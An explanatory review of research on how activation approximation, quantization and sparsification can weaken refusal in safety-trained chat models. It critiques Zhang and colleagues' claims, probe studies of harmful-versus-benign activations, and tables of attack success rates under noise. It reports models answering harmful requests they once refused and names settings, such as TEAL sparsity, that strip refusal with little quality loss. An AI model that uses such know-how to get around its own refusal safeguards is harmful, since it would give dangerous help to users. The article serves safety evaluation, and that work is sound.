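# How language models separate harmful from benign prompts internally, and how numerical error can weaken refusal

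## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A chat model such as Llama or Qwen answers most requests but refuses some, like those for help with identity theft. Before replying, it turns the request into long lists of numbers, and harmful requests tend to produce a different pattern in those numbers than ordinary ones do. People who run these models often compute the numbers approximately, because exact arithmetic takes more memory and time. If the errors make the two patterns harder to tell apart, the model might answer a request it would otherwise have refused.

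In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (USENIX Security Symposium, August 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that numerical error from approximating a model's activations can weaken refusal. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token position. They examined seven approximation techniques and ten openly available models. Their explanation is that activations from harmful prompts cluster together, and approximations "can shift these activations into benign regions to evade safety checks".

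That sentence packs together five claims:

1. The groups exist: activations from harmful prompts lie closer to one another than to activations from benign prompts.
2. Refusal depends on the groups: the model refuses a prompt because its activation lies among the harmful ones.
3. Approximation moves activations by an amount large enough to matter.
4. The movement is toward the benign group, and not just outward in every direction.
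5. That movement causes the lost refusals.

The claim rests on three ideas, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can settle whether harmful and benign prompts form separate groups by looking at activations. To learn whether refusal depends on those groups, they have to change an activation and watch what the model does. Numerical approximation shifts activations almost by definition, so the only open question is how much.

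The direction of movement is harder to establish. If the errors pushed each prompt in a random direction, the harmful and benign groups would overlap, and the model should start refusing some innocent requests as well. A drift of harmful prompts toward the benign group would reduce refusals without that side effect. Zhang and colleagues use both descriptions, writing that harmful activations become "more scattered" and that they "shift". Even a clear drift would not show that it caused the lost refusals, because the same numerical error also reaches the parts of the model that write the reply and could weaken refusal there.

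### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, and revises that vector in a series of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the revision as two additions. If x_i is the vector for the token at position i when it enters a layer, then (leaving out some details such as normalization) the layer computes

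x̃_i = x_i + Attention(x_1, …, x_i)

x_i(next layer) = x̃_i + MLP(x̃_i)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. An error in the first layer therefore stays in the sum and enters the computation of every later layer, where it may grow or fade. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

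A prompt of fifty tokens yields fifty activations at each layer, so comparing whole prompts means choosing among them. Researchers usually choose the last one. Each position can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so only the last position can draw on the entire prompt, and the model predicts the first token of its reply from there. Chat models also wrap the user's message in a template of fixed tokens that mark where the message ends and the reply starts. The last token is normally part of this template and therefore the same for every prompt, so any difference between two prompts' activations at that position comes from attention to earlier tokens. Zhang and colleagues take the last-token activation to reflect the model's general understanding of the input. This is a common working assumption, but one vector may not hold everything the model will use.

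Many studies use cosine similarity to measure how alike two activations are. They multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths, so the result depends only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposites. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, score about 0.71. Zhang and colleagues report that in the first layer of Llama-2-7B-chat, the average similarity among harmful prompts fell from 0.52 to 0.40 under approximation. This means the harmful prompts spread out, but not necessarily that they moved toward or away from the benign prompts, which the calculation doesn't include.

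### Refusal is a learned behaviour

Training a model only to predict text does not specifically teach it to refuse requests. Developers teach refusal afterwards, using example conversations and people's preferences between pairs of replies. According to Arditi and colleagues, this training aims to make the model help with innocuous requests and refuse harmful ones. Both behaviors are stored in the same weights, the fixed numbers that the model learned in training and uses for everything else it does.

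The "safety checks" in the claim are the model's own trained tendency to refuse. No module inside the model reads an activation, compares it with a list of forbidden regions and blocks the reply. An operator can put a separate filter before or after a model, but the claim does not concern such filters. Nobody chose the point at which the model's tendency to refuse fails, and nobody can tell in advance how much numerical error it would take to reach that point.

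There is some reason to expect refusal to be easily disrupted. Arditi and colleagues trace it to a single direction in activation space. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. A model that opens with an apology tends to go on refusing, so if a numerical error makes it open by complying instead, it may comply in the rest of the reply too.

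### What operators approximate, and why

The person who approximates a model is often not the person who tested it. Zhang and colleagues describe a developer who releases a safety-trained model, an application provider who compresses it because memory or computing power is limited, and users who expect the compressed version to behave like the original. Kaya makes the same point about phones and laptops, which mostly run compressed copies, often made by a third party with a single command. Whoever makes the copy usually checks that it is still capable but assumes, without testing, that it still refuses harmful prompts.

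Most such copies have quantized weights, which are stored with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and 3.5 gigabytes plus a little overhead at 4 bits each. At 4 bits, each weight has to be one of sixteen values. Quantization also reduces the data that must be moved for every token, so the model replies faster. The operator rounds the weights once, and the model then uses the same rounded weights for every prompt.

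Quantization can also be applied to the key-value cache, or KV cache, while the weights stay unchanged. When a model generates a token, attention compares a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each earlier token, and uses the match to set how much of that token's value vector to bring in. The model stores the keys and values in the cache to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with the conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) notes that the cache dominates memory use for long texts. Storing each number in the cache at 4 or 2 bits saves a great deal of memory but puts a rounding error into every attention score.

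Zhang and colleagues studied neither of these. They left the weights at full precision and approximated activations inside the MLP, along with the functions applied to them, as the model runs. (The vocabulary is unfortunate here: an activation function is a fixed curve, such as one called GELU, through which the model passes each number, while an activation is the vector of numbers itself.) They distinguish three methods:

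- Polynomialization replaces GELU and similar functions with polynomials. The reason is encrypted inference, in which the server learns nothing about the user's text and the user learns nothing about the model beyond its answer. Encrypted arithmetic handles additions and multiplications far more easily than curves like GELU, and a polynomial needs nothing else. The systems they list run 5.3 to 24.6 times faster than an earlier encrypted protocol.
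- Sparsification sets activation entries close to zero to exactly zero, so that the computer can skip the weights those entries would have multiplied. With half the entries zeroed, one method runs 1.9 times faster than ordinary inference.
- Activation quantization stores the entries with fewer bits, which makes the multiplications cheaper.

Rounding the weights or the cache also changes the activations in later layers, so the same mechanism could in principle operate in all three settings. But the errors arise in different places and have different patterns. A finding about 4-bit weights is therefore indirect evidence about Zhang and colleagues' claim about activations.

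### A rounding example

Signed 4-bit integers run from −8 to 7, but a common scheme uses only −7 to 7 so that the range is symmetric around zero. Suppose the largest absolute value in a vector is 1.4. To convert the entries to these integers, the program first multiplies them by a scale of 7/1.4 = 5. An entry of 0.37 becomes 1.85, which rounds to 2. When the model needs the number again, the program divides 2 by 5 and gets 0.40, an error of 0.03.

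The recoverable values here are 0.2 apart, so rounding changes each entry in the vector by at most 0.1. With 8 bits, the integer grid runs from −127 to 127, the spacing between recoverable values falls to about 0.011, and 0.37 is recovered as roughly 0.375.

The largest entry sets the scale for all the others. If it had been 14 instead of 1.4, the scale would have been 0.5, and 0.37 would have become 0.185 and rounded to zero. One outlier can round many small entries to zero this way, so practical schemes often give each small group of numbers its own scale. Storing the extra scales takes space, so the default 4-bit format in Kaya's study, which uses groups of 64, comes to 4.5 bits per weight.

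Zhang and colleagues give a similar example on a conference poster. They turn (1.4, 3.2, −7.5) into (3, 6, −15) and convert that back to (1.5, 3.0, −7.5). They call this 4-bit quantization, and the formula in their paper uses the same range, from −15 to 15. But that range contains 31 integers, and a 4-bit number can represent only 16 values. As printed, the formula describes rounding about twice as fine as true 4-bit rounding.

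### Measuring refusal and quality

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. The term comes from research on deliberate attacks, but studies of approximation also use it for plain harmful requests, made without any attempt to trick the model. Zhang and colleagues compute it on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, so each harmful answer adds 0.19 percentage points. A low ASR does not necessarily mean that the model refuses, because a model so damaged that it only prints repeated symbols also scores close to zero.

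Results depend on how harmful answers are identified. The simplest method searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, checked such a detector against human labels and found that it missed refusals typed with a curly apostrophe or placed after a long preamble. Their repaired detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusal at 4 bits across eight small models. After calibration against the human labels, the rise in harmful compliance was 2.6 points. A detector that errs equally often before and after quantization can make a real effect look smaller, but it cannot create a false one. A false effect can appear if the error rate changes, for example because the quantized model phrases its refusals differently.

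A refusal flip is a request that the full-precision model refuses and the approximated model answers. Xu and colleagues report flips as a fraction of the original refusals:

flip rate = (refused at 16 bits and answered after quantization) / (refused at 16 bits)

This measure catches changes that an overall rate can hide. If ten refusals turn into answers and ten answers turn into refusals, the refusal rate stays the same. But the measure counts changes in only one direction, so any disturbance will push it above zero. Kaya reports a test that supplied the first words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The 8-bit copies of three models changed the judged outcome on 3 to 10% of prompts, while the overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, well within chance. A few flips from refusal to answer are therefore weak evidence that refusal has weakened, unless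 fewer prompts flip the other way.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. People who compress models rely heavily on this test because it is automatic and takes little compute.

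Perplexity is a poor guide to refusal because it averages over thousands of tokens of ordinary prose, where harmful requests are rare, while a refusal can depend on one token at the start of a reply. For example, a model that always picks the more likely word might give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.52 and the first word of a compliant answer 0.48. An error that swaps those two numbers would make the model comply instead of refusing. An equally small change to the predictions in an encyclopedia article would barely change the average.

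Xu and colleagues found roughly this when they stored Mistral-7B's KV cache at 4 bits. Perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model answered 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Other quality scores can also miss a loss of refusal. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusal fell by at least 12 points, and by 68 in the worst case.

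## Observing the clusters with projections and classifiers

Researchers test whether harmful and benign prompts form separate groups by running a list of each through a model and saving one activation vector per prompt at a chosen layer. With 200 prompts per list and 4,096-entry vectors, this gives 400 points in 4,096 dimensions. The researchers can then project the points onto two dimensions and plot them, or train a classifier on the full vectors and count its mistakes.

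### Flattening the points

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points vary most, and the points are then plotted along the top two. Each plotted coordinate is a weighted sum of a point's original entries, with the same weights for every point. So if a straight line separates the groups in the plot, a flat boundary separates them in the full space. But a PCA plot can hide a real separation, because harmful and benign prompts may differ along a direction in which prompts vary little overall. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured the angle between the line joining the two groups' centres and the top principal component of the benign prompts. The angle averaged 82 degrees across twelve small models, so a plot along that component would show only about a seventh of the distance between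 the centres.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS), the method behind Zhang and colleagues' figure, arranges points in two dimensions so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. Four hundred points have 79,800 pairwise distances but only 800 plotted coordinates, so the plot generally can't match every distance exactly. It tends to preserve large gaps, but it may badly distort the distance between any two particular points.

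t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives up on long distances. It tries to keep each point near its closest neighbours, which makes groups easy to see but can also break one continuous cloud into islands. The width of an island and the space between two islands mean little. A t-SNE plot therefore can't show that one group is tighter than another, or how far a group has moved.

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., 2025) omits projection plots because the standard techniques for making them often distort high-dimensional geometry.

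### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts a label, here harmful or benign. The usual kind is linear. It computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "harmful". One way to choose w is to subtract the average benign activation from the average harmful one. Another is logistic regression, which adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples.

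A probe's perfect fit to its training examples proves very little. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 400 points, even if their labels are random. Saglam and colleagues dropped two scientific topics from their data for this reason, because they had fewer texts on each than some models have dimensions. Scoring the probe on prompts outside its training set avoids this problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) splits the prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set. It also rescales the activations and compresses them to 16 components, fitting both steps on the training prompts alone so that no information about the test prompts leaks into training.

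A gap between clusters in a two-dimensional picture is weaker evidence than a classifier's good score on held-out prompts, because the picture isn't tested on new prompts. Readers see every point at once, already coloured by label, and can't tell how many layers and settings the researchers tried first.

Many studies report a probe's performance as the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so a probe with a high AUC can still misclassify many prompts if its threshold is set badly.

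### Two recent results

Saglam and colleagues used WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and benign prompts. Some of the prompts make their request directly, and others wrap it in a story or a hypothetical. At the final layer of the chat models they tested, direct harmful prompts and direct benign prompts formed well-separated groups. The wrapped prompts lay apart from both groups, and the harmful ones overlapped with the benign ones.

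They then trained a probe on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sort prompts into the four types. They report its overall accuracy as 96.7% in the introduction but 94.06% in the section on the experiment, where they also report an AUC of 0.981 for separating harmful from benign prompts. The probe is a six-layer neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, so its accuracy doesn't show that a flat boundary would do as well. Its training and test prompts also came from the same dataset.

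Llorente-Saguer used flat boundaries and a wider range of models, all with between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each with a base model, a chat model and a copy of the chat model with the refusal direction removed. Llorente-Saguer trained each model's probe on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The test prompts included three sets not used in training, and the average AUC was 0.982. For each entry of the activation vector, these probes used the highest value at any token of the prompt, rather than the value at the last token. When Llorente-Saguer repeated the test with last-token activations on the four chat models, the average rose to 0.993.

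The harmful and benign groups still overlap at the edges. With thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts, the twelve probes caught an average of 80% of harmful ones. The harmful prompts they missed scored lower than the top 1% of benign prompts.

### When the prompt lists give the answer away

AdvBench requests and Alpaca instructions differ in topic, phrasing, length and punctuation as well as in harm. Every AdvBench request ends with a full stop, while almost no Alpaca instruction does. Llorente-Saguer found that this difference alone separates the two lists with an AUC above 0.99, and stripped the final punctuation before fitting any probe. A probe fitted without this step may detect full stops instead of harm.

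Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much probes depend on such cues. They trained each probe on last-token activations from the final layer of a chat model, using one harmful and one benign dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. Naive Bayes, a simple method that uses word counts instead of the model's activations, scored between 84 and 100% on the same task, and usually above 95%. High probe accuracy on these datasets is therefore hardly evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

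Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63 to 92% of the rewritten prompts malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench (another set of harmful requests), the probes correctly labelled 83 to 100% of them benign. So the probes had relied heavily on phrasing. They had also relied on individual words, flagging 40 to 80% of a set of safe questions that contain alarming vocabulary. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) likewise lists "say", "top" and "stopped" among the words that most strongly triggered harm probes.

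The probes did far worse on unfamiliar datasets. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful prompts, then tested them on AdvBench, where they caught between 0.4% and 43% of the harmful requests. The worst probe, on Llama-3.1-70B, flagged 0.4% of AdvBench but 5.4% of Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions. A likely reason is that its harmful training examples were questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca consist mostly of commands, so the probe could do well in training by classifying commands as benign.

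More varied training data helps more on some datasets than on others. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including attempts to trick or hijack a model as well as plain harmful requests. Holding out one whole dataset at a time lowered the AUC from above 0.99 to between 0.83 and 0.92 across four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench without having trained on it, compared with 15% and 42% for Wang and colleagues' two probes on the same model, but it caught only 43% of HarmBench. Fomin also trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source dataset from the activation alone, and it was right 89% of the time. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could often infer the label from the source.

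These failures show what the probes learned, but the activations may contain more. If phrasing is enough to sort the training prompts, the probe doesn't have to learn to detect harm, even where the activations encode it. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was safe, and the answers were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. The models can evidently identify harmful prompts when asked. It is harder to establish whether they do so while reading an ordinary request, and testing this requires prompts whose wording doesn't reveal the label.

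### Matching the wording

XSTest contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. It pairs questions like "How can I kill a Python process?" with questions like "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) divided the prompts into eight groups by type of wording, trained probes on seven and tested them on the eighth. For comparison, Tsatsos trained a text-only classifier on short character sequences from the same prompts. Tsatsos then tested the probes and the classifier on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of toxic prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful.

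| Input to the classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Benign but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B activations | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B activations | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B activations | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B activations | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |

The XSTest results are the best evidence against Wang and colleagues' objection. The probes hadn't been trained on this type of wording, and the same alarming words appeared in both classes, yet the probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. These activations therefore contain something about harm that the classifier couldn't extract from the text. The OR-Bench results weaken this evidence, because the probes' lead shrinks to 0.03 for Llama. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of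 the apparent errors may be bad labels. But the same probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, which suggests that they respond partly to how dangerous a prompt sounds.

Tsatsos used base models, which haven't been through chat training, but the same probes did about as well on XSTest when applied unchanged to the corresponding chat models. The 32-billion-parameter model had the highest AUC, even though its weights were stored at 4 bits. This shows that harmful and benign prompts can be highly separable in a model with 4-bit weights, but without a full-precision copy to compare, it doesn't show whether the lower precision affected separability.

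Llorente-Saguer's probes also separated harmful prompts well from the safe half of XSTest, with an average AUC of at least 0.975 for each harmful dataset. This control is weaker than it looks because the harmful prompts came from other datasets, so they still differed from the safe ones in source and phrasing. That may be why the result is so much better than Tsatsos's.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found that a direction learned from some sources of malicious prompts carried over to an unseen source with an AUC of 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 on Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.74 on Gemma-4-12B. Appending an instruction to classify the message raised the AUC on Gemma to 0.93. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved detection about as much as "malicious" and "benign". They don't claim that their probes detect true harmfulness, but their result suggests that the distinction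 between the groups depends partly on the task the model is about to perform with the prompt.

The choice of benign prompts matters just as much. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses a different measure, based on how uncertain the model's intermediate predictions are. It reports that harmful and benign prompts became harder to tell apart when the benign prompts covered sensitive subjects instead of ordinary chat. One of the sensitive prompts counted as benign is a request for an email that gets a user to reveal login details.

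The boundary also shifts between datasets. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a threshold chosen to block 1% of general instructions blocked 26% of the benign prompts in another benchmark. This complicates any account in which approximation pushes prompts into a "benign region", because that region's location depends on which benign prompts the researchers used to find it.

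### Where in the model the groups separate

Some studies can separate harmful from benign prompts in the early layers. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four model families, the AUC was above 0.92 from the early layers onward. Wang and colleagues got 94 to 98% accuracy on familiar datasets from the first layer alone. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found much weaker separation early on. Its probe at layer 8 had an AUC of only 0.643, while one at layer 16 reached 0.933. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the average position of harmful prompts along a harm direction rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while benign prompts stayed near zero. Activation vectors generally get longer with depth, which could account for part of that rise.

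Much of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts. The first layers mostly encode which words are present, so two lists with different vocabularies separate there whether or not the model has detected any harm. The layer-8 probe that did badly on harm separated two harmless collections of text with an AUC of 0.866, so it was largely detecting topic. Wang and colleagues' results on unseen prompts also fit this explanation, with accuracy on AdvBench of 23 to 33% from the first layer and 32 to 46% from the middle and last layers. On XSTest, where harmful and benign prompts share vocabulary, Tsatsos's selection procedure typically chose layers between about halfway and five-sixths of the way through the model.

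The profile across layers also depends on the probing method. In the Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer's linear probes fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, while a probe that used the angle of each activation stayed above 0.95. The activations still contained the information, but in a form that the linear probes did not detect.

Zhang and colleagues' similarity figures for Llama-2-7B-chat come from the first layer, so a loss of similarity there may reflect how the model encodes the wording of AdvBench more than how it represents harm.

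### Whether the harmful group is tighter

Two groups can be well separated without either being compact. For example, a boundary can perfectly separate two long, thin clouds of points lying side by side, even though many points are closer to the other cloud than to the far end of their own. Finding a boundary is therefore not enough to support Zhang and colleagues' account, in which harmful prompts cluster together and then scatter.

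Harmful prompts may form a tight group in a chat model. Saglam and colleagues found that adding one sentence telling the model to reason step by step separated the activations of otherwise identical questions. They suggest that the sentence makes the replies more alike, which draws the activations together. Refusals also tend to begin alike, so the same effect could draw the activations of harmful prompts together at the last token.

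But prompts from a single source have similar activations anyway. Fomin measured an average similarity of 0.75 between activations from the same dataset and 0.66 between those from different datasets. AdvBench has a uniform style, and Alpaca's everyday instructions cover far more subjects, so AdvBench prompts would probably cluster more tightly even in a model with no representation of harm. Llorente-Saguer tried to identify harmful prompts by their angle from the centre of the benign group, but this mostly failed, with an average AUC below 0.78. A fair test of tightness would compare the spread of harmful and benign prompts from one source, written in the same style, at the same layer.

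### Information the model may not use

A successful probe shows that the activation contains enough information to sort the prompts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats whether the model uses the probe's direction as a separate question. Several directions may sort the prompts. Llorente-Saguer took activations from the same layer in two ways, using either the last token or the highest values across the prompt, and got two directions about 73 degrees apart. Both separated the groups almost perfectly, and removing the last-token direction barely changed the other method's accuracy.

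Base models provide stronger evidence because they have not been trained to refuse. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares three base models with the chat models built from them. The base models separated harmful from benign prompts with AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models. Most of the separation was therefore present before any safety training.

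The same study weakened refusal in chat models by fine-tuning them on a few examples, then tested the fine-tuned models with probes trained on the original versions. In the Llama models, the AUC stayed between 0.892 and 0.997. The probes' original threshold was less reliable, and it performed worse the more the scores had shifted. In Llorente-Saguer's models, removing the refusal direction changed the AUC by at most 0.003, so harmful and benign prompts remained about as separable as before. This fits other evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

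## Adding error to activations: the experiments behind the claim

Probes only read activations, so to learn how numerical error affects refusal, researchers have to add error and see how the model replies. Zhang and colleagues used seven published techniques to approximate the activations of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added random noise to ten models to imitate such techniques. Their abstract mentions the seven techniques and the ten models together, so readers could wrongly conclude that they tried every technique on every model.

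The measurements below come from the study's preprint. Zhang and colleagues dropped "Even" from the title of the version in the USENIX proceedings, but they made the same claims in its abstract.

### The requests and the judge

In each test, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the 520 AdvBench requests and counted the harmful replies. They started with a classifier built for HarmBench, a language model with 13 billion parameters, and found that it sometimes marked harmless replies as harmful. In their example, it marked a reply as harmful when the model had agreed to help, solved a word puzzle that hid a question about money laundering, and then explained that money laundering is illegal. They therefore labelled 120 more replies by hand and trained the classifier on them. All 120 came from the same kind of puzzle attack, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the retrained classifier's accuracy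 on plain AdvBench requests.

They measured quality by perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity doesn't show whether the model still follows instructions or answers questions correctly.

They also wrapped every request in the same template, which begins "Below is an instruction that describes a task", instead of using each model's own chat template. Developers train a model to refuse using its own template, so refusal might be easier to break with an unfamiliar one. Llama-3.1 still refused nearly everything in this format before approximation, but the same errors might weaken refusal less in a product that uses the model's own template.

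### What the errors look like

Each MLP multiplies its input by a matrix called the up-projection, which produces a longer vector. It passes the entries through an activation function α, then multiplies by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return to the original length. Zhang and colleagues describe any approximation as two errors, one added before each matrix:

MLP(x) = (α((x + ε_up) · W_up) + ε_down) · W_down

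They recorded both errors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it processed Alpaca instructions, and plotted histograms for one technique from each family. The errors centred on zero. Errors before the up-projection roughly followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), while those before the down-projection were closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values.

A histogram pools the errors from many entries and discards which entry each one came from. Polynomial approximation and rounding each produce the same error whenever they receive the same input, so similar prompts may receive similar errors. These could push a whole group of prompts in the same direction even if the histogram centres on zero. Independent noise drawn from the fitted curve has no such preferred direction when it enters the model. The histograms also don't show what errors harmful prompts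 receive, because Alpaca consists of ordinary instructions.

### Published techniques on Llama-3.1

Without approximation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful reply to one of the 520 requests (an ASR of 0.19%) and had a perplexity of 8.05. In the table, Iron, BOLT, BumbleBee and NEXUS are systems for encrypted inference. TEAL sets small activation entries to zero, and SmoothQuant and OmniQuant round activations to fewer bits.

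| Technique | Setting | Perplexity | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | full precision | 8.05 | 0.19% |
| Iron | polynomial | 43.74 | 58.07% |
| BOLT | polynomial | 15.81 | 35.76% |
| BumbleBee | polynomial | 11.28 | 20.56% |
| NEXUS | polynomial | 12.93 | 21.15% |
| TEAL | 10% of entries zeroed | 8.05 | 5.00% |
| TEAL | 25% zeroed | 8.09 | 28.85% |
| TEAL | 50% zeroed | 8.57 | 57.12% |
| TEAL | 90% zeroed | 206.47 | 0.02% |
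| SmoothQuant | 8-bit activations | 9.56 | 41.92% |
| SmoothQuant | 4-bit activations | 10.35 | 55.19% |
| OmniQuant | 8-bit activations | 9.85 | 33.46% |
| OmniQuant | 4-bit activations | 10.79 | 47.11% |

The TEAL results are the most convincing. With a tenth of the entries zeroed, perplexity didn't change to two decimal places, but the model answered 26 harmful requests instead of one. With half zeroed, it answered 297, while perplexity rose by only 6%. The share of harmful requests answered rose steadily from 5% to 57%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and people would choose to zero half the entries for speed.

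At 90%, a perplexity of 206 shows that the model was broken, so the near-zero ASR doesn't mean that refusal recovered. (The printed 0.02% can't be exact, because it is less than one request out of 520.)

The polynomial rows are weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues say that for private inference they give "the theoretical equivalent noise", which suggests that they added noise of a matching size instead of running the encrypted systems. The published polynomials also replace GELU, while Llama-3.1 uses SwiGLU. Perplexity rose by at least 40% in all four rows, so quality fell along with refusal.

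For SmoothQuant, the standard deviation of the fitted error before the up-projection was 0.027 at 8 bits and 0.035 at 4 bits, an increase of only 30%. OmniQuant shows the same pattern. The rounding errors should grow by a factor of about 18, because going from 8 bits to 4 widens the spacing between recoverable values by about that much. The two settings may have differed in some other way, such as how many entries shared a scale, but Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. Until it is explained, the 42% ASR at 8 bits is doubtful evidence of what careful 8-bit rounding does.

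The size of the error also doesn't predict the damage. BumbleBee and 8-bit SmoothQuant have almost identical fitted errors (0.026 and 0.027 before the up-projection, and 0.018 and 0.019 on the Laplace scale before the down-projection). Yet the ASR was about twice as high with SmoothQuant, and its perplexity was lower. If the numbers are right, something other than size matters, and the obvious candidate is the pattern of the errors, which the histograms don't show.

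### Random noise on ten models

For the other nine models, the evidence comes from simulated noise. Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise before the up-projection or Laplace noise before the down-projection, and increased it step by step. The ASR generally peaked while perplexity was still fairly low. With more noise, perplexity rose sharply and the ASR fell sharply, as the models began to output strings like "####" or "I'm I'm I'm".

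They call the noise level with the highest ASR the "most vulnerable approximation". These are the results at that level for noise before the up-projection:

| Model | ASR, no noise | ASR at the peak | Perplexity, no noise | Perplexity at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.34% | 56.73% | 7.84 | 7.91 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.00% | 47.88% | 7.07 | 8.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19% | 69.23% | 8.05 | 14.79 |
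| Phi-3-Mini | 0.00% | 82.61% | 6.71 | 24.79 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.77% | 79.50% | 6.86 | 21.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.61% | 73.18% | 6.13 | 6.40 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.15% | 82.47% | 4.61 | 12.09 |
| Zephyr-7B | 22.31% | 88.30% | 7.01 | 7.76 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.38% | 52.16% | 8.46 | 14.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00% | 37.48% | 5.74 | 5.81 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lose safety before they lose utility. In their introduction, they give the example of Llama-3.1, whose ASR rose from 0.19% to 69.23% with "almost no impact on utility". Their table contradicts the claim about utility. At the noise level that produced the 69.23% ASR, perplexity rose by 84%, from 8.05 to 14.79. This means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 12% to about 7%. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.075, which was also larger than the fitted error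 of any polynomial or quantization technique they studied. The largest of those was 0.064, for Iron.

The general conclusion still holds despite the bad example. With noise, Llama-2-7B went from answering 1% of the requests to 57%, while its perplexity rose by less than 1%. Qwen2.5-32B went from none to 37%, with a similarly small change in perplexity. These two models refused almost everything before the noise was added and still predicted text normally afterwards, so general damage to the model is a poor explanation of their results. Mistral-7B's perplexity also barely changed, but it already answered a third of the requests without noise, so it had fewer refusals that noise could remove.

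Most of the other results are less clear. Across the 20 combinations of model and injection point, counting noise before either matrix, perplexity at the ASR peak rose by less than 10% in five and by more than 50% in nine. Measuring at the peak is a harsh test, because somewhat less noise may still cause many harmful replies with a much smaller rise in perplexity. The curves that Zhang and colleagues plot suggest that this is common. Reporting the ASR at a fixed loss of quality, such as a 5% rise in perplexity, would have been more useful, since people who compress models choose their settings that way.

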